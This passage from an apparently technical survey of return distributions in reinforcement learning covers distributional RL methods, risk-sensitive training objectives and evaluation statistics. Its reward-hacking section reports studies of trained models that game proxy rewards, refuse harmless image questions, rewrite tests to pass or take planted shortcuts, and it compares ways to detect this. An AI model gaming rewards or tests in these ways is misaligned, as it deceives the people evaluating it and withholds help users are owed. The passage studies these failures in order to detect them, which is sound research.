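where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q_c$ is the part that comes from reward type $c$. For Lunar Lander, the types include the crash penalty, the landing bonus and the cost of fuel. To explain why an agent prefers one action to another, the method finds the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If an action is 30 points better for landing safely, 8 points better for fuel and 17 points worse for everything else, the landing advantage is enough.

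The parts are informative only if they all describe the same policy. An earlier method, HRA, calculates each part as if the agent would go on to do whatever is best for that type of reward. In a grid world with gold and treasure, an HRA agent directly below the treasure walked into a wall until the episode ended, collecting neither reward. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode at once, so the total for that move didn't include the gold. The totals for the other moves included both rewards, because the gold part was calculated as if the agent would fetch the gold next, and the treasure part as if it would take the treasure.

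Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this error by choosing the next action with the highest total value and updating every part as if the agent will take that action. In the grid world, the resulting values nearly matched the exact ones. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to actor-critic algorithms, the family that includes SAC, and uses the separate values to find out why training fails.

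Decomposition covers only what the designers thought to reward or penalise. If the reward function ignores broken dishes, none of its parts will record them. *IR$^3$* (2026) looks for such faults in learned rewards by finding features that contribute unusually strongly to the scores of bad responses. But it needs examples of bad responses that scored highly, so someone must already have recognised the problem.

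### When the reward rises and the outcome does not

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward, which is the reward the training program computes, without producing the outcome the designers want. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a test for one form of it. The warning sign is a stretch of training in which the mean proxy reward, $\hat J$, rises while independently measured performance, $J$, falls. The test misses exploits that exist from the start and those that raise the proxy reward but leave performance unchanged. It also requires a measurement of $J$, which most training programs don't have.

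Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One proxy reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. After the smallest model was trained with this reward, 42.6% of its responses were reward hacking, as judged by a larger model. Average response quality fell by about one point on a ten-point scale, although the proxy reward rose.

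The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, hacked the reward in 18.3% of its responses, but 54.9% of them were worse than before reinforcement learning. A reward that compared answers with a reference reduced these figures to 11.9% and 26.4%. In a separate test with questions about charts, a reward for format alone rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting value.

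Yao and colleagues also found that, in several settings, hacking was more common among responses whose proxy reward had risen during reinforcement learning than among responses in general. The gains in reward were therefore concentrated in hacked responses, which is a reason to inspect the responses whose reward rose most. These results depend on a judge model that can make mistakes, though it had far more information than the rewards were based on.

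Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a known flaw into the reward so that they could tell when hacking began. A judge model scored each response, and the training program added 0.5 if the response had an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Hacking appeared in six of eight settings, where the proxy reward (the judge's score plus any bonus) kept rising while the judge's score alone fell or levelled off. The estimated onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. Hacking began earlier with features that often accompanied good answers early in training, probably because training rewarded both together.

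The onset also varies between runs with the same setup. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on programming tasks whose tests the model could cheat. It defined the onset as the first step at which the model cheated in at least half of its attempts. The onset differed between training recipes and between repeated runs of one recipe, and a model that cheated more before training didn't always reach the threshold sooner.

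### Looking for an early warning

In principle, the distribution of proxy rewards could reveal a hack before the mean does. If 5% of responses have the feature that earns the extra 0.5, the mean rises by only 0.025, which is easy to overlook. Those responses form a small second cluster of higher scores if the other scores lie close together, but they are hard to distinguish if the other scores already vary widely.

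Even a visible cluster would be ambiguous, because a useful new skill can also appear in 5% of responses and raise their scores. As either behaviour becomes more common, the mean rises, while the spread of scores first grows and then shrinks. Someone has to read the responses in the new cluster to learn which behaviour produced it.

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward statistics could warn of reward hacking while training an image generator with four reward models. They generated 50 images from the same prompt at each of five checkpoints. Human experts judged that one of the reward models, HPS, had caused hacking from step 200 onwards, but neither the mean nor the standard deviation of the scores showed a clear anomaly at that point. The mean HPS score fell only slightly, from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.253 at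 step 200.

A third statistic, the KL divergence, did change. It measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it more than doubled for all four reward models between steps 100 and 200. But it fell back by step 300, although the hacking continued, and it didn't show that HPS was the cause. It also gave no evidence of an early warning, since it rose at the same checkpoint where the experts first saw the problem. The experiment used one prompt and took measurements 100 steps apart, so it could hardly have shown a lead of a few steps.

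*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes a detector that combines the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the reward with trends and sudden changes over time. An alarm from such a detector doesn't show whether the shape of the reward distribution contributed anything beyond the mean.

In the experiments with built-in flaws, Wang, Hao and colleagues compared ways of finding the onset from training logs. Monitors that examined the model's reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six cases, whether or not they could see the proxy score. In the three cases they caught, their total error was 217 steps without the score and 300 with it. An automated agent that compared responses from early and late checkpoints found all six, with a total error of 120 steps. The agent could also see the scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much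 they helped it, but access to the scores alone did not help the simpler monitors.

The more promising forecasts rely on other information. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested how well a model could predict what the proxy would accept and reason about the proxy's flaws. The results predicted the onset and severity of hacking while visible hacking was still rare. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to small training runs in which they had labelled each attempt as correct, hacking or other. For eight new recipes, it predicted the median onset of hacking with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each recipe.

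None of these studies shows that the shape of the proxy reward distribution alone warns of hacking earlier than its mean. A fair test would give one detector only the mean and another the whole distribution, then compare how early each detects hacking at the same false-alarm rate. Both detectors would be applied to the same labelled runs, including some with genuine improvement and some with hacking.

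### How hacking can look like success

Once a hack has spread to nearly every episode, the distribution can look better than that of an honest agent. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues used a reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for any other response. If a share $q$ of responses uses the phrase, the mean reward is $6q - 1$ and the standard deviation is $6\sqrt{q(1-q)}$:

| Responses with the phrase | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
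|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.94 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 99% | 4.94 | 0.60 |

The last row is for a model that refuses nearly everything, and its rewards are high and narrowly distributed, with almost no failures. A model that had mastered a useful task with the same two rewards would have an identical row. In the actual test, the algorithm RLOO reached high rewards faster than GRPO or DAPO, but with the smallest model it made 79.5% of the responses to harmless questions worse than before.

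A hack can score more consistently than honest work because it avoids the difficulty of the task. For example, a program that rewrites the tests can pass all of them, even on hard problems where an honest programmer may fail. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) cites earlier work in which hacking alone was enough to get nearly perfect scores on some major benchmarks.

When two behaviours have the same reward, no statistic of the rewards can distinguish them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score from a flawed evaluator. Collecting more scores from that evaluator doesn't help, so telling them apart requires another source of information about the outcome.

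A second reward model can provide some of that information. When Ba and colleagues trained their image generator with CLIP as the only reward model, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3% at step 400. Of the three models not used in training, ICT had risen by 6.2%, while HPS and HP had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. The four changes average to a gain of about 1.6%, which would hide the disagreement. Ba and colleagues therefore count the share of images that improve according to every model. But ICT's rise shows that a second evaluator may share the first one's errors, and human judgements or a direct measurement of the result are safer where feasible.

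The final result may not be enough to detect hacking either. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. In one task, two judge models agreed on 41 cases of hacking, and all 41 judgements relied on the agent's recorded steps rather than anything directly visible in its submitted code. Evaluators should therefore read trajectories from the highest-scoring episodes as well as the lowest-scoring ones. If 10% of the highest-scoring episodes are hacks that a careful reader would recognise, a random sample of 29 from that group has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

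## Predicting the return distribution

An evaluator can estimate a policy's return distribution by running many complete episodes and plotting their returns. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns to predict the distribution and can adjust the prediction after every step. This works because the return from one situation is the immediate reward plus the return, usually discounted, from the next situation.

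### Learning from single steps

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Richard Bellman's equation from the 1950s relates it to the expected return one step later:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(S',A')] ,$$

where $R$ is the reward for this step, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $S'$ and $A'$ the next state and action. After a single step, the agent can calculate $R + \gamma Q(S',A')$ and move its old prediction a little towards that value. It doesn't have to wait for the episode to end, because its current prediction for the next state stands in for all later rewards. These values are biased as long as the predictions are wrong, but they often vary less than complete returns.

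Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, base a learning algorithm on the same equation without the expectations:

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R + \gamma Z(S',A') .$$

Here $Z(s,a)$ is the random return, and the $D$ means both sides have the same probability distribution. The randomness on the right comes from the reward, the next state and action, and everything that follows.

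Suppose a step earns 10 points, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the return from the next state is 100 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Discounting turns these two outcomes into 90 and 0, and adding the reward makes them 100 and 10. The return before the step is 100 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3. Its mean is 73, which the ordinary Bellman equation also gives (10 + 0.9 × 70), but the distribution also shows the two possible returns.

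If half of these steps lead instead to a state whose return is always 50, the earlier state has three possible returns: 100, 55 and 10. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) points out that the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Practical algorithms therefore have to approximate the distribution.

Without approximation, repeated use of the equation leads to the correct distributions if the policy stays fixed. Bellemare and colleagues prove that each round shrinks the largest error over all states and actions by at least the factor $\gamma$. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average gap between the quantiles of two distributions:

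$$W_1(F,G) = \int_0^1 \big|F^{-1}(u) - G^{-1}(u)\big|\,du .$$

Policy A always returns 70, while policy B returns 100 in 70% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Their means are equal, but their return distributions are 42 points apart by this measure.

This guarantee does not hold for an agent that changes its policy as it learns. Suppose one action leads to A's returns and another to B's. A tiny error in either estimated mean decides which action the agent prefers. Whenever that preference switches, the predicted distribution for earlier states jumps between one value and two clusters, while the predicted mean hardly changes. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the means still converge to their optimal values, but the distributions may never converge.

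### Two ways to store a distribution

The categorical method of Bellemare and colleagues uses a fixed, evenly spaced grid of possible returns and learns a probability for each. To update these probabilities, the agent takes the predicted distribution at the next state, multiplies each grid value by $\gamma$ and adds the reward. The results usually fall between grid values, so the method divides the probability of each result between its two neighbours, giving more to the closer one.

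With a grid of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, the return of 10 in the example lies halfway between 0 and 20, so those two values each receive half of its 0.3 probability. The mean is still 73, but the variance rises from 1,701 to 1,731. The prediction now includes a 0.15 probability of a return of 0, which can't happen, and CVaR 0.1 falls from 10 to 0. A finer grid would reduce the error.

Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, found that the categorical method overestimated the variance in a chain of states where errors could build up. The method learns the expected return exactly if its grid of return values covers all possible returns. Any return below the grid counts as the lowest value on it, so a prediction can't distinguish a catastrophe from an ordinary bad result if the designer set the lower limit too high.

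Quantile methods do the reverse: they fix the probabilities and learn the returns. The agent stores $m$ values $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$ for each state, each with probability $1/m$. The value $\theta_i$ should approach the quantile at level $\tau_i = (2i-1)/2m$. After a step with reward $R$, the update is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\tau_i - \mathbf{1}\big[R + \gamma\theta'_j < \theta_i\big]\Big),$$

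where $\theta'_j$ are the stored values at the next state, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the bracketed term is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The value $\theta_i$ rises if fewer than a share $\tau_i$ of the targets lie below it and falls if more do.

With four stored values, the levels are 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%. The quantiles of B's returns at these levels are 0, 100, 100 and 100, so the prediction has a failure rate of 25% instead of 30% and a mean of 75 instead of 70. Ten values would describe B exactly. QR-DQN, a widely used quantile algorithm, stores 200 values, with the lowest at the 0.25% level. Even if all 200 values are correct, a catastrophe with a probability below 0.25% doesn't affect any of them.

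No update can move a stored value by more than $\alpha$, however extreme the reward. In their 2024 analysis of quantile learning, Rowland and colleagues use this property to prove that the stored values converge for a fixed policy, under weaker conditions than proofs for expected returns usually require. But the values may converge to any of several sets, which generally only approximate the true quantiles.

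### Summaries that can be computed exactly

Rowland and colleagues (2019) studied which summaries of the return a step-by-step calculation can compute exactly. They call a set of summaries Bellman closed if its values at one state can be calculated from the reward, the discount factor and the same summaries at the next states, using a formula that works in every environment.

The mean is Bellman closed on its own, since the Bellman equation uses nothing but means. The second moment, $\mathbb{E}[Z^2]$, needs the mean as well. If the reward is independent of what follows it, then

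$$\mathbb{E}[Z^2] = \mathbb{E}[R^2] + 2\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R]\,\mathbb{E}[Z'] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[Z'^2] ,$$

where $Z'$ is the return from the next state. In the example with a reward of 10, this gives 100 + 1,260 + 5,670 = 7,030, and subtracting $73^2$ gives the correct variance of 1,701. In the same way, the third moment needs the first two, and so on. When several next states are possible, the formula averages their moments according to their probabilities.

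Quantiles and CVaR don't average in this way. Suppose the agent moves to state X or state Y with equal probability, with no reward for the move and no discounting. The return from X is always 50. The return from Y is either 0 or 100, and the probability of 0 is 15% in one environment and 40% in another.

| | Y returns 0 in 15% of cases | Y returns 0 in 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile at X and at Y | 50 and 0 | 50 and 0 |
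| CVaR 0.1 at X and at Y | 50 and 0 | 50 and 0 |
| Chance of a return of 0 before the move | 7.5% | 20% |
| 10% quantile before the move | 50 | 0 |
| CVaR 0.1 before the move | 12.5 | 0 |

The two environments have the same 10% quantile and CVaR 0.1 at X and Y, but different values one step earlier. No formula could calculate the earlier step's values from those at X and Y alone, because the values at X and Y don't include how often Y returns 0.

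Rowland and colleagues prove a general version for discounted returns. The only finite sets of summaries of the form $\mathbb{E}[h(Z)]$ that are Bellman closed are those equivalent to the moments up to some order. The categorical method's summaries aren't closed, although the method gets the mean right. Quantiles can't be written as $\mathbb{E}[h(Z)]$, but a separate proof shows that the sets used by quantile methods aren't closed either. For undiscounted returns, Marthe and colleagues show that closed sets can also include exponential utilities and their products with powers of the return.

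An algorithm that stores other summaries has to fill in the missing information at every step, and it can do so badly. Rowland and colleagues tried to learn expectiles, which generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. Their first version treated the stored expectiles as possible returns, and the predicted variance collapsed to zero. A corrected version first constructed a distribution whose expectiles matched the stored ones, then applied the Bellman equation to it, and this kept the distribution accurate through the whole chain.

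Storing more quantiles reduces the error, but the guarantees are weak for tails. For episodes of $H$ steps whose returns lie in a range of width $\Delta$, Marthe and colleagues prove that $N$ stored quantiles give an error in CVaR of at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{H\Delta}{2N} ,$$

where $\alpha$ is now the CVaR level. With 100 steps, a range of 100 points and 200 quantiles, the bound for CVaR 0.1 is 250 points, more than the whole range. Actual errors can be much smaller. In a test on a chain of 70 states with a known distribution, the CVaR error was several times below the bound, though it grew with the square of the chain's length, as the theory predicts. For quantile methods with discounting, Rowland and colleagues bound only the average error over all stored quantiles, which can be small even if the lowest quantile is far off.

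### Choosing actions by more than the mean

Calculating a summary for a given policy is easier than finding the policy that maximises it. The usual planning method works backwards from the end of the episode and chooses the best action in each state by comparing the returns still to come. Marthe and colleagues prove that, for undiscounted episodes of limited length, the only continuous objectives this method can always maximise are the mean and exponential utilities, or objectives that rank policies the same way. This limit applies even with exact return distributions.

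One requirement is the independence axiom from expected utility theory, which rules out quantiles and CVaR. The other is that adding the same reward to two options must not reverse the preference between them. Maximizing the chance of reaching a pass mark violates the second requirement. Suppose an agent needs a total of 100 points and has to choose between A and B. If it has earned nothing, B is better because it reaches the mark 70% of the time and A never does. If it has already earned 30 points, A is better because it always reaches the mark, while B still does so only 70% of the time.

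Ávila Pires and colleagues get around the second requirement by adding past rewards to the state, as a quantity they call stock. It starts at a value $c_0$ that the designer chooses, and after each reward it becomes

$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma} .$$

For the pass mark, $c_0$ is −100. Without discounting, the stock is −70 after the agent has earned 30 points, so it needs a further return of at least 70. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the stock would be −77.8, because later points count for less. For CVaR, the designer chooses $c_0$ to match the reference point in the earlier formula.

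Predicting whole distributions matters more once the state includes stock. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that planning with distributions can then maximise some objectives that planning with expected values cannot. They also built a learning agent, DηN, that combines stock with QR-DQN. In the Atari game Pong, a single trained agent could reach different specified scores when given different initial stocks. DηN approximates the distributions, so the results for exact planning don't guarantee that it finds the best policy.

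### Predicted and measured returns

A predicted distribution could be useful to an evaluator because it applies to a particular state. For the delivery robot that fails only on wet floors, a good predictor that can detect the wet floor would predict a return near 0 on wet days and 100 on dry ones.

But the prediction usually describes discounted returns rather than measured episode totals. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a 128-point crash penalty after 500 steps lowers the discounted return at the start by only 0.84 points, so even a perfect prediction would hardly show it. The prediction also depends on the starting state and first action, so an evaluator has to average over both before comparing it with results from many starts.

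The distribution also doesn't include uncertainty about how the environment works. In an unfamiliar situation, the network may predict a narrow distribution around the wrong returns.

*Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests predictions against known distributions. In one environment, a risky action has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe two steps later. The paper compares its method, SV-DRL, with several methods that store 128 equally likely returns. Each stored return has a probability of about 0.8%, so these methods can't represent a 0.5% risk. Their estimates were wrong by a factor of more than 100, while SV-DRL's was wrong by a factor of about 1.2.

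SV-DRL avoids the limit by learning a smooth distribution from which it can draw as many returns as needed. However, it estimated the severity of the catastrophe less accurately than a method that stored 2,048 returns. For the worst 0.1% of returns, SV-DRL's CVaR was off by 6.9 points, compared with 0.3 for the other method. The smooth distribution also fails when returns take only a few distinct values, so the method then uses a limited set of stored returns instead.

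The paper also trained agents on four simulated robots, then froze each policy and compared its measured discounted returns with the predictions. The shape error in the table is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and measured returns after removing any difference in means, divided by the standard deviation of the measured returns. This version of the distance squares the gaps. SAC predicts only the mean, so it has no shape error. IQN is a quantile method, and energy MMD stores a set of equally likely returns.

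| Robot | SAC return | SV-DRL return | IQN return | Energy MMD return | SV-DRL shape error | IQN shape error | Energy MMD shape error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,014 | 8,720 | 9,219 | 10,098 | 0.43 | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d | 5,372 | 5,514 | 5,083 | 5,609 | 0.92 | 3.99 | 2.08 |
| Hopper | 2,187 | 2,187 | 2,019 | 2,180 | 2.25 | 10.36 | 21.26 |
| Ant | 2,426 | 2,429 | 2,411 | 2,928 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

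By this definition, a prediction with no spread would have a shape error of 1. On Hopper, all three distributional methods had errors above 1, although SV-DRL's confidence interval extends down to 0.87. Hopper's returns may vary so little that even small absolute errors produce a large shape error, but the predicted spread would still mislead an evaluator.

Methods with higher returns didn't consistently make more accurate predictions. On Hopper, energy MMD had almost the same return as SV-DRL but more than nine times the shape error. On HalfCheetah, SV-DRL predicted the shape most accurately but had the lowest return. Each result comes from only five to ten training runs, and many of the confidence intervals overlap.

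An agent can benefit from distributional learning even if the predicted tails are wrong. Many of these agents choose the action with the highest predicted mean, so errors in the tails matter only if they distort the mean. Predicting many values may also help the network learn useful features. Marthe and colleagues note that an agent that chooses actions by a summary other than the mean may explore differently and learn faster, even though it doesn't find the best policy for that summary.

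Methods that penalise predicted tails, or predicted skewness or kurtosis as Jabs and colleagues' method does, depend more directly on how accurately the shape of the return distribution is predicted. One simple check is to run the frozen policy repeatedly from the same state and first action, and count how many discounted returns fall below the predicted 10% quantile. About 10% should if the return distribution is continuous. This doesn't test the far tail, which needs many more episodes.

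### Training for more than the mean reward

Developers can also build the shape of the return distribution into the training objective without predicting it. The training program instead estimates the shape from a group of attempts at the same prompt. Two methods from 2026 do this for neural networks whose attempts are scored.

Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning (TailRL), the method that Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested on screenshots, starts from the curve whose area is the mean reward, the probability that the reward exceeds each threshold $\tau$. It maximises the average logarithm of the curve:

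$$J_{\text{TailRL}} = \int_0^1 \log P(r > \tau)\,d\tau .$$

The logarithm weights each threshold by $1/P(r > \tau)$. The same small increase in probability therefore counts 50 times as much at a threshold that 1% of attempts exceed as at one that 50% exceed.

With a limited group of attempts, the program divides one unit of credit at each threshold among the attempts that exceed it. Suppose four attempts have rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The three attempts with rewards above 0 share the credit up to 0.5, and the best one gets all of it above 0.5. The four weights are 0, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67. After the program subtracts the average weight of 0.25, the two middle attempts have negative weights, so training makes them less likely, whereas training on the mean reward would make them neither more nor less likely.

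TailRL can help when a model might otherwise settle on a safe but mediocre solution. In the experiment on speeding up programs, models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original program. Over 98% of their attempts were correct, but their mean reward stayed just below 1, the value for an unchanged program. TailRL produced correct programs less often but reached a mean reward of 2.92. Its best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, while the best from the other two methods was on average slower than the original.

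TailRL also did better on the mean than the methods meant to maximise it, because those methods stopped exploring. The result therefore doesn't show that the mean was the wrong goal. TailRL's advantage also depends on the initial model. In a maze task, GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably when the initial model rarely found a shortest path, but the differences between methods narrowed when it found one more often.

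TailRL doesn't generally protect against bad outcomes. If we divide the returns of A and B by 100, its objective is $\log 0.7$, or −0.36, for B and minus infinity for A, because A's return never exceeds 0.7. TailRL therefore ranks B above A, although B fails in 30% of episodes. This ranking suits a user who can make many attempts and keep the best, but not one who needs every attempt to work.

Multi-Moment Policy Optimization (MMPO), which Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, present, is concerned with differences between problems. For each problem, the model has some probability $F$ of failing on a single attempt. MMPO minimises

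$$\mathbb{E}[F] + \mathbb{E}[F^2] + \dots + \mathbb{E}[F^T] ,$$

with each expectation taken over problems. Since $\mathbb{E}[F^k]$ is 1 minus pass@k, this is the same as maximising the sum of pass@1 to pass@T. It also minimises the expected number of attempts up to the first success, counted as $T+1$ if the first $T$ attempts all fail.

With $T = 4$, the specialist that always solves half of the problems needs 3 attempts on average by this count. The erratic agent with a 50% chance on every problem needs about 1.9. MMPO therefore ranks the erratic agent higher, although both have the same mean reward.

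It also gives harder problems more weight. At $T = 4$, a problem with a 90% failure rate has 6.6 times the weight of one with a 10% failure rate. If training maximised only pass@4, the ratio would be 729. Zhang and colleagues argue that such extreme weights can harm performance on a single attempt.

Two language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, were trained with this objective and tested on five sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 34.7% for the smaller model and 47.6% for the larger, compared with 33.9% and 45.0% after training with GRPO. For the larger model, the advantage over GRPO grew from 2.6 percentage points with one attempt to 4.0 with 16, as one would expect from the objective.

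The gains weren't uniform. The smaller model scored lower than it did with GRPO on both sets of AIME competition problems (10.6% compared with 12.1%, and 5.4% compared with 7.3%). Results also dropped substantially when Zhang and colleagues used more than four moments, which they attribute to noisy estimates from only eight attempts per problem. For each method, they reported the checkpoint with the best average on the test problems themselves. This can favour a method whose results fluctuate more, so the smaller model's 0.8-point lead is particularly uncertain.

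## The cost of measuring more than the mean

A tail measure uses only part of the data, so estimating it takes more episodes than estimating the mean. The standard error of the mean is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent episodes. If returns are normally distributed, the standard error is about 1.9 times as large for CVaR 0.1 and about 4.6 times as large for CVaR 0.01. An evaluator therefore needs 3.7 times as many episodes to estimate CVaR 0.1 as precisely as the mean, and 21 times as many for CVaR 0.01.

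Rare failures further increase the number of episodes needed. For policy C, which returns 72 in 99% of episodes and −128 in the rest, CVaR 0.1 has ten times the standard error of the mean, so estimating it as precisely takes 100 times as many episodes.

### How many episodes a tail needs

If a failure occurs in each episode with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 0.01, 100 episodes contain no failure 37% of the time, and an evaluator needs 299 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. When $p$ is 0.001, the evaluator needs 2,995. An evaluator who has seen no failure in $n$ episodes can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

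Measuring a failure rate takes more episodes than observing a single failure. Estimating a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 episodes. An evaluator comparing two policies needs about 2,300 episodes of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the price of the whole distribution:

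$$P\Big(\sup_z\big|\hat F_n(z)-F(z)\big|>\varepsilon\Big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\hat F_n(z)$ is the share of the $n$ observed returns that are $z$ or less. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a 5% chance of error, the answer is 738 episodes, whatever the shape of the distribution. The observed median then lies between the true 45% and 55% quantiles, which is often good enough. But if 1% of the observed episodes failed, the inequality allows a true failure rate of anything up to 6%. Narrowing the whole curve to half a percentage point takes 73,778 episodes, nearly 50 times as many as the single failure rate. The inequality is so demanding because it covers every threshold at once, including those in the middle of the distribution, where observed shares vary most.

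CVaR 0.1 from 100 episodes is the average of the ten lowest returns. For policy C the true value is 52, but the estimate is 72 if the rare return never appears, 52 if it appears once and 32 if it appears twice. Estimates of 72 and 52 each occur in about 37% of evaluations, and the estimate is 32 or lower in the remaining 26%.

### Why extra episodes cannot replace training runs

Running more test episodes makes the score of one trained policy more precise, but it doesn't show how policies from other training runs would perform. In the hovering experiment in *GzDRL*, every checkpoint flew the same 20 test episodes, yet the scores of the five runs with different training seeds varied widely, and adding episodes would not have brought them closer together.

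Suppose an algorithm produces policies with success rates around 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. Five runs with 100 test episodes each give the average a standard error of about 3.2 points. The standard error falls to 2.3 points with 1,000 episodes per run and to 2.2 with a million. Twenty runs with 100 episodes each reduce it to 1.6.

Pooling all episodes as if they were independent understates the uncertainty in their average. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent that attempted 20 tasks 20 times each and had an average success rate of 0.48. The standard error was 0.025 when they treated the 400 attempts as independent, but 0.073 when they accounted for attempts at the same task sharing its difficulty. The same algebra applies to episodes that share a training run, so pooling them makes the confidence interval for an algorithm too narrow.

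The best division of a fixed budget depends on prices. If a training run costs $c_{\text{run}}$ and a test episode $c_{\text{ep}}$, the most efficient number of episodes per run is

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{run}}}{c_{\text{ep}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{ep}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}} ,$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{ep}}$ is the variance between episodes of one policy and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ the variance between the true means of different runs. In the example, the ratio of variances is 100. If a training run costs as much as 10,000 episodes, the formula gives 1,000 episodes per run. *WATERFALL* (2026), which automates the design of reward functions, uses that number where its simulators are fast enough, with five or ten training runs per reward function. A thousand episodes keep the standard error of each policy's success rate at or below 1.6 points.

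Someone who plans to deploy one particular policy can ignore the other training runs and spend the whole evaluation budget on episodes of that policy. Those episodes still have to resemble the conditions of use because, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, running more episodes can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### Comparing whole distributions

Sometimes one distribution is better than another for everyone who prefers higher returns. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard definition of this relation, called first-order stochastic dominance. Returns $X$ dominate returns $Y$ if

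$$F_X(z)\le F_Y(z)\quad\text{for every } z ,$$

so that for every threshold, $X$ is no more likely than $Y$ to end at or below it. This holds exactly when $X$ has at least as high an expected utility for every utility function that never decreases as returns rise. It also implies that the mean of $X$ is at least as high. First-order dominance can't separate two different distributions with the same mean, because if one curve is nowhere above the other and the areas are equal, the curves must coincide.

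Second-order stochastic dominance asks for agreement only among people who are risk-averse or neutral. The condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z-X,0)\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z-Y,0)\big]\quad\text{for every } z ,$$

which compares the average shortfall below every possible target. An equivalent condition is that $X$ has at least as high a CVaR at every level. Policy A, which always returns 70, dominates both B and C in this sense, but neither B nor C dominates the other.

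Four invented policies show how often summaries can disagree:

| Policy | Returns | Mean | Median | CVaR 0.1 | 5th to 95th percentile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackpot | 60 (80%), 200 (20%) | 88 | 60 | 60 | 140 |
| All-or-nothing | 100 (75%), 0 (25%) | 75 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Steady | 65 (40%), 85 (60%) | 77 | 85 | 65 | 20 |
| Constant | 50 (100%) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The jackpot policy has the best mean, the all-or-nothing policy the best median, the steady policy the best CVaR and the constant policy the narrowest range. Each measure depends on a different part of the distribution, and the range doesn't depend on how high the returns are. Dominance rules out two of the policies without anyone having to choose a measure. The constant policy always returns less than the jackpot and steady policies, so both dominate it in the first-order sense. The steady policy dominates the all-or-nothing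 policy in the second-order sense, so nobody who dislikes risk needs to consider the latter.

That leaves the jackpot and steady policies, whose curves cross. The steady policy has the higher CVaR for every share of worst episodes below about 90%, while the jackpot policy has the higher mean. No general rule can rank the two, but an evaluator can report where the curves cross and let users apply their own pass mark or utility function. If every plausible user has a pass mark between 61 and 65, for example, the steady policy is better for all of them, even though the curves cross elsewhere.

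Estimated curves may also cross by chance, especially in the tails. With 738 episodes of each policy, a gap of more than 10 percentage points between the two observed curves indicates a real difference with at least 90% confidence. Smaller gaps may be noise. No finite test can establish dominance in the far tail without further assumptions, because a failure too rare to appear in the test could reverse the order there.

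Mean return and CVaR sometimes rank methods differently in practice. In *RAMAC*, which tests methods that learn from recorded data, FQL had a mean return of 411 on one version of the two-legged walker, compared with 97 for DiffusionQL. But FQL's CVaR 0.1 was 5 and DiffusionQL's was 48. The order also reversed on one version of the hopping robot. Each CVaR is the average of only the worst five of 50 episodes, so a single DiffusionQL episode scoring 215 points lower would have erased the gap on the walker, and 55 points would have been enough on the hopper. The paper's own method, RADAC, had the best mean and the best CVaR on all six tasks, so the choice between mean and CVaR affected only the ranking of its competitors.

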